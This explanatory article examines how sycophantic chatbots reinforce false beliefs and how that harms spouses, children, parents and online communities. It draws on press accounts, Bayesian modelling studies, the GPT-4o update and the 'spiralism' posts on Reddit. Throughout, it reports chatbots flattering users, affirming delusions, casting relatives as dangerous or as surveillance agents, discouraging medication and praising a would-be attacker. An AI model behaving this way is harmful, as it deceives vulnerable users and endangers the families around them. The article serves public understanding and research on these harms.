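# Harm to Families and Communities from AI-Reinforced Belief Spirals

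## What an AI-reinforced belief spiral is and whom it reaches

An AI-reinforced belief spiral is a series of chatbot conversations in which a user grows more certain of a false or implausible belief that the chatbot affirms or elaborates. The user may come to think that he has made a great mathematical discovery, that the chatbot is conscious, or that his relatives are spying on him. Journalists began to report such cases in 2025, and most research since then concerns the users. The harm can also reach third parties, meaning people who took no part in the conversations. These include spouses, children, parents, former partners, online communities, and sometimes strangers named in the belief.

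A chatbot is a program that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT, the best known, runs on a large language model, a neural network that developers first train to predict text and then adjust using ratings. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score sample replies and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) explain in *Technological folie à deux* that raters reward agreement because people like to hear their own views supported, so the model learns to agree. This tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user beyond what the facts warrant is called sycophancy.

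### Delusion, psychosis and a disputed name

A delusion is a false belief that does not change in response to contrary evidence. Psychiatrists call it persecutory if it is about being harmed and grandiose if it is about having special powers or importance. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, marked by delusions, hallucinations (perceiving things that are not there) or disordered thought.

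In the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?*, the Columbia University psychiatrist Ragy Girgis places conviction on a scale up to 100% and calls a belief a delusion only at 100%. Someone at 99% still has some doubt that a clinician can work with. Girgis says a chatbot typically reinforces an unusual idea that the person already holds, and that the worst case is a move from 99% to 100%, because he regards full conviction as irreversible. A family can suffer well before that point. For example, a husband who is 70% sure that his wife is working against him has no delusion by this definition, but their marriage is already in trouble.

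The popular name for this phenomenon is "AI psychosis", which is not a recognised diagnosis. In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) give arguments for and against the term. A familiar label might prompt doctors to ask new patients about chatbot use, give researchers common criteria for counting cases, and put pressure on companies. But the reported cases consist mostly of delusions, with few hallucinations and little disordered thought, so "psychosis" describes them poorly. The label also implies a cause that nobody has established, may stigmatise people, and is already applied loosely to mania and to emotional dependence on a chatbot. Au Yeung and colleagues prefer "AI-associated psychosis", which they define as psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen alongside heavy chatbot use, with no claim about cause. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging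 From AI Chatbot Interactions*, keep the popular term but use it only as a description.

John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who treats psychosis, told the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026) that he had expected a wave of patients that never came. He thinks people now apply the label "AI psychosis" to any case that involves a chatbot. He and two co-authors distinguish four roles a chatbot can play. It may be the catalyst of symptoms in someone with no history of them (very rare, he thinks), the amplifier of an existing illness, the co-author of a story that leads to risky acts, or merely the object of the delusion. The distinction matters to relatives because taking the chatbot away will probably not stop the illness if the chatbot is only the object of the delusion.

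The term "belief spiral" avoids part of this dispute because it describes a pattern of conversation and doesn't require a diagnosis. Whether chatbots cause psychosis is a separate, unresolved question.

### How the loop works

A spiral often starts with everyday use. At some point the user offers an idea, perhaps tentatively. The chatbot affirms it and adds detail, technical vocabulary and a suggestion for what to do next. The user becomes more confident and states the idea more firmly in the next message. Because the model bases each reply on the conversation so far, its next reply is firmer too.

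Dohnány and colleagues call this bidirectional belief amplification. They tested it over 300 conversations of ten turns each, in which one copy of a small OpenAI model played a user with some level of paranoia and another played the chatbot. Each side's paranoia increased the other's. No human took part, and the researchers had instructed some of the chatbot copies to reinforce paranoia, so the experiment demonstrates the loop in text but doesn't establish how strongly it affects people.

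In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) add two factors to sycophancy. Chatbots mirror the user's language, and they tailor what they produce to that user's history and ideas. A friend would also eventually get bored or irritated and change the subject, but a chatbot does not. One man in a press report, with no earlier mental illness, spent over 300 hours in conversation with a chatbot. The philosopher Osler (2025) argues in *Hallucinating with AI* that users experience a chatbot as a conversational partner, so its agreement feels like confirmation from a second person, which a notebook or a search engine cannot provide.

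In ordinary life, a strange idea often fades when the people nearby object to it. But a user in a spiral can take the objection back to the chatbot, which has only the user's account of the quarrel. Augustin and colleagues recount a case from press reports in which a man switched off a printer he shared with his mother, and she reacted angrily. The chatbot reportedly suggested that her response was "disproportionate and aligned with someone protecting a surveillance asset". Her anger might have made him reconsider, but instead it became more evidence against her. A single transcript cannot show how often chatbots answer this way, but it shows how arguing harder can backfire on a relative.

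### Why agreement is so persuasive

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly repeated agreement can raise a person's confidence. Suppose a user gives his theory of physics 1 chance in 100 of being right, which is odds of 1 to 99. He describes it to a chatbot, which agrees. He gives this the same weight as agreement from a careful colleague who is twice as likely to agree with a right theory as with a wrong one. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on new evidence, he should double his odds. After one agreement, his odds are 2 to 99. After seven, they are 128 to 99, a belief of about 56%, and after fourteen, his belief is above 99%.

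He is wrong to double the odds after each reply, because a chatbot that always agrees would have agreed just as readily with a wrong theory. Its agreement is no evidence that the theory is right, so after seven replies the odds should still be 1 to 99.

That user reasons badly about his source. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, asked whether perfect reasoning would protect him. They modelled a user who is unsure about a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and who begins at 50% for each. Every round of conversation has four steps:

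1. The user voices one of the two opinions, choosing each as often as she currently believes it.
2. The chatbot privately draws two relevant facts. Each points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. An impartial reply picks at random and reports truthfully. A sycophantic reply picks whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, and may invent it.
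4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, taking the chatbot to be impartial.

A number π, between 0 and 1, sets the share of the chatbot's replies that are sycophantic. The chatbot isn't set up to promote any particular answer. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened half the time with a chatbot that was always sycophantic, because the user became certain of whichever opinion she voiced first. Even at π = 0.1, the rate was clearly above the impartial baseline. A chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of her opinion, also misled some users, but fewer than the sycophantic chatbot did at every value of π, and that difference is due to sycophancy.

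A sycophantic chatbot limited to true facts caused fewer spirals, but it still caused them. In the model, the chatbot has two facts to choose from, each with a 40% chance of pointing the wrong way. If the user voices the false opinion, a fully sycophantic chatbot reports a misleading fact whenever it has at least one, which happens 1 − (3/5)², or 64%, of the time. An impartial chatbot would do so only 40% of the time. If the user voices the true opinion, the sycophantic chatbot reports a misleading fact only when both point the wrong way, which is 16% of the time. The user's beliefs therefore affect which facts she hears, but she treats those facts as if they were chosen at random. As a result, once she is more than about 71% confident in the false answer, the average reply pushes her further towards it, even though every reply is true.

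Chandra and colleagues gave a second user full knowledge of how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies and let her estimate π, its level of sycophancy, during the conversation. This made her spirals much rarer, but they stayed above the baseline when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher levels, she noticed the flattery and stopped listening. A chatbot that flattered her by selecting true information did more harm than one that made information up, presumably because selection is harder to detect than fabrication.

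This establishes that a spiral does not require a foolish or ill user, but not how often real users spiral. Chandra and colleagues cite a benchmark that puts π for leading models at 50% to 70%. Au Yeung and colleagues take a figure of under 15% from the same benchmark, counting only the cases in which a model dropped a correct answer to match a user's wrong one. Neither figure measures exactly what π represents. The model of the spiral also leaves out everyone except the user and the chatbot. A sister's doubts, for example, would be evidence from outside the conversation, and would pull the user back towards the truth for as long as the user trusted her.

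### From a 2023 warning to the GPT-4o update

In an August 2023 editorial, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard argued that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to them, partly because it is disorienting to talk to something that seems alive while knowing it is a machine. There were no verified cases then. According to PsyPost, he illustrated the risk with imagined ones, including a user who thinks a foreign intelligence agency is spying through the chatbot and another who believes he has devised a plan to save the planet. Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* reports that he has since heard from many users and "especially from their relatives". He says he is quite certain that chatbots can trigger delusions, but that his opinion is no substitute for testing.

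Sycophancy became a public issue in April 2025, after OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April and began withdrawing it on the 28th. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) concedes that the new version went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". The company had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and it believes that this and other changes together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the automated tests looked good and users in a small trial liked it. No test before release measured sycophancy. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

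This update alone cannot explain belief spirals. The faulty version was live for about five days, too short to account for conversations that ran for weeks, and OpenAI went back to an earlier GPT-4o whose sycophancy its staff had already been discussing.

Later that year OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's main interface. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) notes that some users mourned the old model. In August 2026 Au Yeung and colleagues wrote that recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were still sycophantic. They relied on a 2025 test in which every model reinforced simulated users' delusions to some degree and offered help or a warning in only about 40% of the turns that called for it. Most reported harms also involve models in use in 2025, and the behaviour of newer models in very long conversations is much less well documented.

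### How harm reaches other people

Third parties can come to harm by at least six routes, and one household may meet several of them together.

The most obvious harm to families is the loss of the relationship. Chandra and colleagues retell the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe and cut ties with his family on a chatbot's advice. Even when people don't cut ties, the hours they spend with the chatbot leave less time for their families.

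People in a belief spiral may also come to see their relatives as enemies or unbelievers. If the belief is persecutory, they may suspect the people they live with because those people are close at hand. If it is grandiose, they may see a relative who doubts it as too limited to understand. Former partners can be drawn in too. The man with the printer had a chatbot examine a restaurant receipt, and it claimed to find references to his mother and his ex-girlfriend.

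When a user neglects work or spends savings on the supposed discovery, his spouse and children can also lose money or their home, because they depend on the same income and lease. A less familiar harm comes from messages the chatbot writes. A user can have it draft his side of a family argument, and his wife then receives pages of fluent prose based entirely on his version of events.

Violence is the gravest way these spirals harm other people, though Østergaard judges it very rare. The targets can be strangers. Osler discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who in 2021 told a companion chatbot that he planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The chatbot told him he was "well trained", and he went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow.

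The last way a belief spiral reaches other people is through the work of caring for the user. Girgis advises that someone, such as a clinician, spouse or friend, should watch for trouble and ask the user to spend less time with the chatbot. In practice, relatives will do much of this, and they will also manage appointments, pay bills and lose sleep. Researchers call the emotional, practical and financial strain of looking after an ill person "caregiver burden". In a belief spiral, the person receiving care may already see the carer as an enemy.

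Knox and colleagues offer one of the few frameworks that include harm to people other than the user. They define a companion as any AI system that gives a person companionship, whether or not its makers intended it to, and they sort the possible harms into those to the user, to the user's relationships with other people, and to society. By their definition, a companion causes harm if it leaves the user or anyone else worse off than they would have been without it or with a better-designed one. One trait they examine is a companion's show of jealousy or neediness when the user turns to other people, as when Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a married reporter in 2023 that he and his spouse did not love each other. They present their causal links as hypotheses for others to test. They place sycophancy and the delusions it may contribute to among the harms to the user. When they discuss relationships,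 they focus mostly on the user who withdraws and say little about the debts or fear of the person left behind.

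## Press accounts from partners, parents and siblings

Most of what the public knows about the families of people in belief spirals comes from relatives who talked to journalists. Miles Klee of Rolling Stone published some of the first interviews in May 2025, and he retold one in the KQED podcast episode *AI Prophets and Spiritual Delusions*. A woman he calls Kat and her husband had both come out of long marriages, and they had agreed to base the new one on "facts and reason". He started using a chatbot to write messages to her, then asked it philosophical questions. Within weeks, by her account, she barely recognised him, and he thought he could save the universe. At their last meeting he made her switch off her phone for fear of spies and said he knew "secrets so mind-blowing she wouldn't even believe them", and she then broke off contact.

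Futurism, a technology news site, and The New York Times followed with accounts in June 2025, and other outlets have published more since. One of the latest is Cole's (2026) story in *Tell Everyone* about the former partner of a man who died by suicide after allegedly becoming emotionally reliant on ChatGPT.

Most of these are second-hand reports from a user's relative, partner or friend. A wife is a good witness to who in her household stopped sleeping, lost a job or moved out, but she usually doesn't know what the chatbot wrote to her husband or what he believed before he started using it.

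### A marriage of nearly 15 years

*ChatGPT Is Blowing Up Marriages*, Dupré's 2025 report for Futurism, draws on interviews with more than a dozen people who think a chatbot played a key role in the end of their relationship. One man and his wife had been together for just under 15 years and had two children. They nearly separated in 2023 but reconciled, and he thought the next two years were very good.

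In the summer of 2025, the couple began having arguments again that they had settled years before. The husband eventually worked out that his wife had been going over them with ChatGPT, in long conversations by text and by voice. As he saw it, she reacted to each reply with more complaints, and the replies always cast him as the villain. The marriage broke down in about four weeks. When their ten-year-old son sent a message asking them not to divorce, she had ChatGPT answer it.

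The couple agreed to part, and for a while they were civil. Then she made a large purchase, although they had promised each other not to before filing. He was furious and asked ChatGPT about it himself. By his account, it described her behaviour as manipulative, calculating and reckless, told him she had crossed a major line, and suggested what his lawyer should file. The next day his lawyer told him the purchase was fine, and he realised that he had gone down "the same spiral".

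His own lapse is the most informative part of the story. If ChatGPT would agree with whichever spouse was typing, what it said about him to his wife was no evidence of what he was like, just as a chatbot's automatic agreement is no evidence for an amateur's theory of physics.

### A relapse and an arrest

Another man told Dupré that his wife had managed her bipolar disorder well throughout their relationship. The disorder causes episodes of depression and of mania, a state of extreme energy in which people may hardly sleep and may act recklessly. Earlier in 2025 she had started using ChatGPT for help with writing. Soon she was staying up late to talk to it about spiritual matters, and she believed she had reached a mystical entity inside it.

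She stopped taking her medication and got worse quickly. She became hostile to her husband and to her elderly mother, who lived with them, and she followed him around the house reading aloud what ChatGPT had written about him and their marriage. One evening she turned aggressive towards her mother. When her husband stepped in, she shoved him into a door, and her mother rang the police. The officers arrested the wife for domestic violence, and she spent the night in jail.

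He had hoped they could live apart for a time and then get back together, but they are now divorcing. He and her family urge her to get treatment. She says nothing is wrong with her and that he is the one who needs a therapist.

This is one of the better documented stories because court records confirm the details of the arrest, though they do not establish what set off the relapse. The husband says ChatGPT came first, then the sleepless nights, then the decision to stop the medication. But sleeplessness and sudden spiritual conviction are also common signs of mania, so the nightly conversations may have been an early symptom of an episode that had already begun. Both explanations could be partly right, since lost sleep makes mania worse and a chatbot is available all night. Girgis, the Columbia psychiatrist, similarly compares chatbots to peer pressure that can "fan the flames" in someone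 who is already vulnerable, in Futurism's *People Are Becoming Obsessed with ChatGPT and Spiraling Into Severe Delusions* (2025).

### The "spark bearer" in Idaho

Travis Tanner, an auto mechanic, first used ChatGPT for work, partly to communicate with Spanish-speaking colleagues. One night in late April 2025 he talked to it about religion and noticed that it was responding differently. The chatbot took the name Lumina and called him a "spark bearer" who was "ready to guide". He came to believe that his mission was to awaken others.

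CNN (2025) interviewed both Travis and his wife, Kay, who supplied screenshots. She said he got angry when she called the chatbot ChatGPT, because to him it was a being, and that she struggled to get his attention at the children's bedtime. She also said the chatbot told him the couple had been together "11 times in a previous life". That is kinder to her than what many spouses report, but she feared it would one day advise him to leave her for not believing. In East Idaho News' *Idaho man says ChatGPT sparked a 'spiritual awakening'*, the reporter asked whether she felt she was losing her husband, and she answered, "To an extent, yeah."

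Travis described the same weeks as an improvement. He said he was less angry, more at peace and more patient with his four children. He also said he knew ChatGPT was not sentient and did not have psychosis himself, though he thought the technology could lead to a mental break. He told CNN that if "believing in God is losing touch with reality," then a lot of people are out of touch with it.

Travis and his wife, Kay, agree on much of what happened but disagree about whether it did any harm. They also disagree about whether he thinks the chatbot Lumina is alive, which is the first thing a psychiatrist would want to know. If CNN had spoken only to Kay, the story would read like a plain case of delusion. Travis's awakening coincided with OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update, but he still believed in it two months after OpenAI withdrew that version.

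### What the accounts have in common

Heavy use typically begins with a practical task, so relatives notice it late. One husband wanted help with a screenplay. Futurism's *People Are Being Involuntarily Committed, Jailed After Spiraling Into "ChatGPT Psychosis"* (2025) describes another who was planning a permaculture and construction project. Within about 12 weeks he believed he had created a sentient AI and "broken" mathematics and physics, and he had lost his job. He told his wife she would understand if she talked to ChatGPT herself, but she saw only flattery on his screen. She and a friend went to buy petrol for the drive to the hospital and came back to find him apparently about to kill himself. The friend called an ambulance, and the hospital had him committed.

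Partners often notice a change in language before they know the reason. One man who had moved out of the family home began receiving messages from his wife that mixed spiritual and therapeutic phrases, and he wondered whether she had joined a cult. Almost everything she now writes to him about childcare and court matters is text from ChatGPT. "I'm treated like an employee," he told Dupré. In the podcast episode *AI Confessions*, a man called Rob says his wife began using mystical language and ran all her communication through AI before she filed for divorce.

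The user and the chatbot also tend to treat the partner as the problem to solve. Dupré obtained a recording of two married women in a moving car with their young children in the back. The driver describes their quarrels to ChatGPT's voice mode and asks it to respond as if "a million therapists" were answering. It replies, loudly, that most marriage therapists would consider her wife's responses "unfair and emotionally harmful". The wife has asked not to fight in front of the children, which ChatGPT calls "avoidance through boundaries". The wife also has to ask the driver to keep her eyes on the road.

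In other homes, generated text took the place of conversation. One woman's husband answered her complaints with "pages and pages" of generated text defending his view. She told him she would gladly hear what he had learned from ChatGPT if he put it in his own words. The exchange was lopsided because he could produce 30 pages in moments and she had to read them. A man in another couple said his wife now writes this way to her family and friends too.

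Outside help can become another source of conflict. One man cited ChatGPT's opinions in couples counselling when the counsellor disagreed with him. His former wife said he refused to go back after that session.

The similarities between these accounts are some evidence of a real pattern, because most of the families did not know each other. But they can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because reporters who look for marriages that ended over ChatGPT will find them, and Futurism asks for such stories within its articles.

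### Parents and siblings

Parents and siblings seldom leave the way a spouse can, and their accounts mostly describe trying to get someone into care. One woman told Futurism about her sister, who had controlled her schizophrenia with medication for years. The sister began using ChatGPT heavily, said it had told her she was not schizophrenic, and stopped taking the medication. She called the chatbot her best friend. The family expected to have to wait for a full psychotic episode before they could "force her into proper care".

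A mother in Utah complained to the US Federal Trade Commission in March 2025 that ChatGPT was advising her son not to take his prescribed medication and telling him his parents were dangerous. She wrote that he was having a delusional breakdown and that she could not find a phone number for OpenAI. Gizmodo's *'This Was Trauma by Simulation'* printed her complaint, one of 93 about ChatGPT that the site obtained under freedom of information law. The agency had removed the names, so Gizmodo could not verify her account. If it is accurate, ChatGPT gave the son a reason to distrust his parents, the people most likely to notice if he stopped taking his medication.

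Relatives can also make matters worse without knowing it. Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), an investigation for The Observer, describes Jim, a 51-year-old sign-maker in the west of England who talked to xAI's chatbot Grok for hours at a time, stopped sleeping and thought he was having a fatal brain haemorrhage. For weeks his family took him to doctors and emergency departments, which sent him home. During that time, the family encouraged him to use his laptop because nothing else kept him still. His sister, Susie, said it would not have occurred to them that the laptop might be the cause.

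Jim suspected the chatbot but could not make himself understood. In April 2025 he damaged a neighbour's property and called the police, hoping to force a medical assessment, and the authorities detained him under the Mental Health Act. His doctors now believe that his long chatbot use led to a psychotic episode. He had a history of childhood nightmares, cannabis use from the age of 13, a brief heroin addiction and post-traumatic stress disorder, but had not had psychosis before. Jim, his partner Megan and his sister all spoke to the reporters, and few published cases have as many witnesses.

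### Delusion and one-sided advice

Many of the people Dupré interviewed describe a partner who took a quarrel to a chatbot and came back with its judgment, rather than a partner with delusions. This is probably the more common experience, and it can be mild. *It's like my husband has got himself an AI therapist* (2026), an advice column in The Irish Times, answers a wife who feels "very judged by AI" and whose husband says he now feels fully heard. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has said that a girlfriend broke up with him by having ChatGPT explain how badly he had behaved. He didn't feel too bad because he disagreed with it.

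Jon Kole, a psychiatrist and medical director of the meditation app Headspace, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that a common element in so-called AI psychosis is "difficulty determining what is real or not". This difficulty can appear as a provably false belief or as a feeling of closeness to an AI persona that has no basis in fact. A woman who thinks she has contacted an entity inside ChatGPT fits this description, but one who thinks her husband is unsupportive does not, and she may well be right.

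Accusations of abuse are harder to classify. Several people told Dupré that their spouses suddenly accused them of abuse after long, therapy-like conversations with ChatGPT. The accused spouses vehemently deny it, but an abuser would deny it just as firmly. The accusation could be a false belief that grew over weeks of agreement from the chatbot, or it could be true and the chatbot could be where a frightened person first put it into words. Conversations about a marriage are a belief spiral only if the belief they strengthen is false or implausible, and an outsider often cannot tell whether an accusation of abuse is either.

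Some people also move from one kind of conversation to the other. The wife whose messages sounded like those of a cult combined complaints about the marriage with spiritual claims. The conversations involving a mystical entity that the woman with bipolar disorder had also included commentary on her husband.

### Would these marriages have ended anyway?

Dupré herself raises the main objection, that some of these relationships may have been bad and the advice to leave may have been sound. The people she interviewed admit to money worries and stress at work, and some admit to substance abuse or clashes over parenting. Nearly all of them are in divorce proceedings, often with a custody dispute, so they have a reason to portray the other parent as under the influence of a machine. The speed of the collapse is also ambiguous, because a husband who saw his marriage fail in four weeks may have missed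 years of unhappiness that his wife never mentioned. Rob, in *AI Confessions*, wonders how much of the blame is his.

This objection is strongest when the divorce is the only sign of harm. A court record of an arrest or a hospital admission is harder to attribute to an unhappy marriage, because an unhappy marriage does not make someone believe she has reached a mystical entity. But the objection still limits what can be concluded from the remaining stories, and it probably applies to a good share of them.

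The advice could have been right even if the chatbot had no basis for it. A chatbot that hears only one side and tends to agree with it would encourage people to leave good marriages as well as bad ones. Anna Lembke, a professor of addiction medicine at Stanford, told Dupré that a good therapist helps people recognise their blind spots and see the other person's perspective. OpenAI set a similar standard in August 2025, when it wrote that if a user asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, ChatGPT "shouldn't give you an answer" but should help the user think it through. The replies in the car recording fall well short of that standard.

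Relatives disagree about how much the chatbot mattered. One woman told Futurism that ChatGPT "wasn't the only factor" in her former partner's breakdown but that it sped it up. Another person was certain that a loved one would never have spiralled without it. Interviews can't settle this, because nobody saw how the same person would have fared without a chatbot.

### What reporters could check

Dupré reviewed chat logs, messages between spouses, social media posts and court records, but for most of the stories she does not say which documents support them, and she keeps everyone anonymous. As published, the account of the four-week collapse depends mainly on the husband's word and does not include his wife's response.

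Relatives and friends gave Futurism screenshots for its June 2025 reports. In one conversation, ChatGPT told a man that it had found evidence the FBI was targeting him and that he could reach secret CIA files with his mind. "You are not crazy," it added. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist, read the conversations and concluded that the chatbot was worsening delusions. Joseph Pierre, a specialist in psychosis at the University of California, San Francisco, reviewed the later cases and agreed that the people appeared to have delusional psychosis. The screenshots are good evidence of what the chatbot wrote, but relatives chose which ones to share, and the psychiatrists judged from documents without examining anyone.

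Anonymity also makes it hard to count the affected families, because two accounts may describe the same one. In June 2025 a friend told Futurism about a woman with bipolar disorder who had used ChatGPT to write an e-book, decided she was a prophet and stopped her medication. She may be the woman whose husband later spoke to Dupré. A podcast from Wondermind features "Phil", a father of two whose wife of fifteen years grew dependent on ChatGPT over two weeks, bought a car on impulse and filed for divorce. He could be the husband whose marriage failed in four weeks.

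### Users' own accounts, and couples who stayed together

Most users who talk to reporters have recovered, and they often support their families' accounts. A man in his early forties with no history of mental illness told Futurism about ten days of delusion that began when he used ChatGPT to cope with a stressful new job. He believed that the lives of his wife and children were in danger and that only he could save them. He remembers crawling towards his wife and begging her to listen. She saw him rambling about mind reading and called 911. In a moment of clarity he thanked her, told her "You did the right thing", and went to hospital voluntarily.

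Chad Nicholls of Ohio asked ChatGPT for parenting advice and ended up discussing his own childhood trauma. ChatGPT told him he had discovered a new way to train AI. He recounts in CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* that he then spent six months and a good deal of money working on a free therapy chatbot, often until two in the morning and again from six. During that time he withdrew from his family. The story doesn't quote them, so it gives only his side.

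Some couples stay together. The Observer still described Megan as Jim's partner a year after his detention, and the Tanners were married when CNN spoke to them. None of the separated couples in these stories has reunited, though Dupré was looking for relationships that had ended. Dex, who moderates a support group for users and relatives, lost his marriage after his wife said she was communicating with spirits through ChatGPT. In Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), he says he once hoped other members would show him how to reconnect with her, but he has given up on that. Former users told him that their spirals made them feel important and heard, and he wonders whether he had failed to make her feel that way.

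In a happier case, Dom Versaci and Abella Bala, a couple in Los Angeles, use ChatGPT as a couples therapist and credit it with saving their relationship, according to The Express Tribune's *AI Saves a Marriage!* (2025). If both partners describe the quarrel, the chatbot at least has two accounts to work from, unlike in the cases of the women in the car and the couple married for nearly 15 years.

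### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's answers to reporters have become more specific. In its first reply to Futurism, in June 2025, the company called ChatGPT a general-purpose tool meant to be "factual, neutral, and safety-minded". Later that month it acknowledged that people were forming bonds with the chatbot and said it was working to reduce ways ChatGPT might "unintentionally reinforce or amplify existing, negative behavior". It had also hired a psychiatrist. By 2026 it was telling CBS News that it trains its models to recognise distress and calm conversations, and that it had added break reminders and strengthened replies in long conversations. According to OpenAI, GPT-5 cut sycophantic replies from 14.5% to under 6%.

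These measures concern the user, and relatives come up mainly as people to whom ChatGPT can send someone in distress. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that when a conversation is going down a rabbit hole, the company tries to suggest that users talk to their family. That advice is sensible early on but much less useful once a user believes that his parents are dangerous. When Futurism asked OpenAI what people should do if someone they love has a breakdown after using ChatGPT, the company had no response.

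## Online communities, workplaces and strangers drawn in

Travis Tanner, the mechanic in Idaho, believed that his mission was to awaken others. In the spring of 2025, many other ChatGPT users came to similar beliefs and posted about them on public forums, where most readers were strangers. People outside the family can lose time and attention to a belief spiral, face accusations or harassment, or be recruited as believers. There is reasonable evidence that forums and their moderators lost time. The evidence of harassment comes from a few scattered cases, and most writing about recruitment is conjecture.

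### Spiralism

The researcher Adele Lopez searched by hand through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit. Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes a pattern that became much more common at the start of April 2025. A user would report having "awakened" a chatbot, usually GPT-4o. Some weeks later, the user would post an introduction in several Reddit forums about AI sentience, with a few lines of their own followed by a long manifesto by the chatbot. The user would gradually post less about their earlier interests. By June or July, some users were pasting in chatbot text for almost every comment, and pairs of chatbots held long conversations through people who copied the messages back and forth.

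The texts repeatedly mentioned spirals, recursion and consciousness. They often gave the user a title such as "Flamebearer", similar to "spark bearer" in Tanner's conversations. Lopez named this loose, quasi-religious set of ideas "spiralism", in which "the Spiral" stands for the unity, self-awareness and growth of AI.

OpenAI released its sycophantic update in late April, too late to have started the boom. Lopez suspects an update from 27 March instead, based only on the timing.

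Many of these users may not have been in a belief spiral. Lopez calls psychosis the exception and many cases benign, though most seemed harmful because the chatbot reinforced false beliefs. Lopez says little about what those beliefs were, which was the main objection of a commenter called nostalgebraist. Someone who sincerely thinks a chatbot is a suffering mind has an ordinary, generous reason to post on its behalf, so an account of the texts alone leaves out why people spread them. Lopez replied that naming users' delusions might expose them to hostile attention, and that they acted out of self-importance as well as altruism. Either motive would help explain Lopez's observation that users kept posting after forums removed their posts.

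### How users spread the belief

Lopez wrote a second article for CivAI, a nonprofit that explains AI risks to the public. According to the article, *Parasitic AI* (2026), about 30% of the cases led to some kind of project. Users founded subreddits, chat servers and websites. They campaigned for AI rights and published manifestos, many explicitly intended for the training data of future models. They also shared "seeds", short prompts designed to make another person's chatbot take on a similar character.

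The most detailed recruitment plan comes from a conversation between two chatbots in base64, a standard code for writing text as letters and digits. Lopez decoded it and presumes that the users passing the messages along no longer knew what they contained. One message set a schedule of three short posts a day on X, one Reddit comment a day and two Medium articles a week. Its first task for recruits was to paste a seed into several AI systems and report back. Lopez does not show that anyone followed the plan.

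Users also made their own appeals. The Verge's 2026 report on spiralism describes a Reddit post in which a user called the Spiral a fundamental constant of reality and complained that people refused to believe in it. According to the summary in AInauten's *AI-Bots gründen eine Religion und Menschen ziehen sofort mit*, the user ended the post by asking readers to spread the knowledge through books, scientific papers, social media, videos and music.

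### Few signs of converts

Most of this effort seems to have reached few people. According to Brinsa's *A Religion With No Church* (2026), The Verge found that many spiralist accounts drew little or no engagement. The finding is rough, because Brinsa gives no counts of views or replies, and engagement doesn't include people who read a post without responding.

TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026) reports Lopez's estimate that there were about 10,000 cases at one time in 2025 on social platforms including Reddit, Discord and LinkedIn. That would be about one in 50,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users that spring. The estimate is uncertain and leaves out anyone who kept the belief private.

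Two people can arrive at the same ideas because one read the other's posts or because both talked to the same model, so the 10,000 cases should not all be counted as recruits. Much of the evidence supports the second explanation. Lopez writes in the CivAI article that the behaviour usually seemed to appear without a seed. Some users were upset to find their private insights on other people's accounts and thought someone had stolen them, which suggests that they had not got the ideas from those accounts. Lopez also produced spiralism-like behaviour in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model whose training data ends in August 2024, months before the first wave of posts. If a model can generate these themes without having been trained on the posts, deleting every seed on Reddit would not prevent new cases.

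Some evidence supports the other side. In the few full transcripts Lopez found, the user had often started with a seed they had come across. Lopez tried a few seeds on a version of GPT-5, and about half the time they produced the right sort of character. This shows that a seed can change what a chatbot writes, but not that it changes what a person believes. Anyone who pastes one in is probably curious already.

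Curiosity alone may be enough to draw someone into a belief spiral. One commenter on Lopez's first article had heard that people were getting chatbots to develop personas and wanted to study this. By the commenter's account, this led to an altered mental state that lasted from April until late June 2025. It also led to several blog posts about a basically impossible theory of physics and an angry podcast. Nobody has verified the story, but it is a plausible example of a public craze drawing in someone new.

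Converts may be easier to find in an established group than on an open forum, because the group's members already trust one another. Doug Belshaw's blog post *ChatGPT Prime, "an immortal spiritual being in synthetic form"* quotes a report about a group devoted to remote viewing, a supposed form of clairvoyance. The group's founder opened a thread "for synthetic intelligences awakening into presence" and for their human partners, and signed it as ChatGPT Prime. The founder had a ready audience, unlike most of the Reddit posters, but the quoted passage does not mention any member who adopted the belief.

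Lopez goes further and hypothesizes that the chatbot characters are like parasites that use people to reproduce. In *Persona Parasitology*, Douglas points out that the talk of parasites has so far been fairly descriptive, and asks what it would predict. One commenter on Lopez's article suggested looking at how much of a character comes from the seed and how much from the model. If the seed contributes little, it only triggers something the model could already do, and the character is less like a parasite that passes from host to host. The Gemma result suggests that the seed does contribute little.

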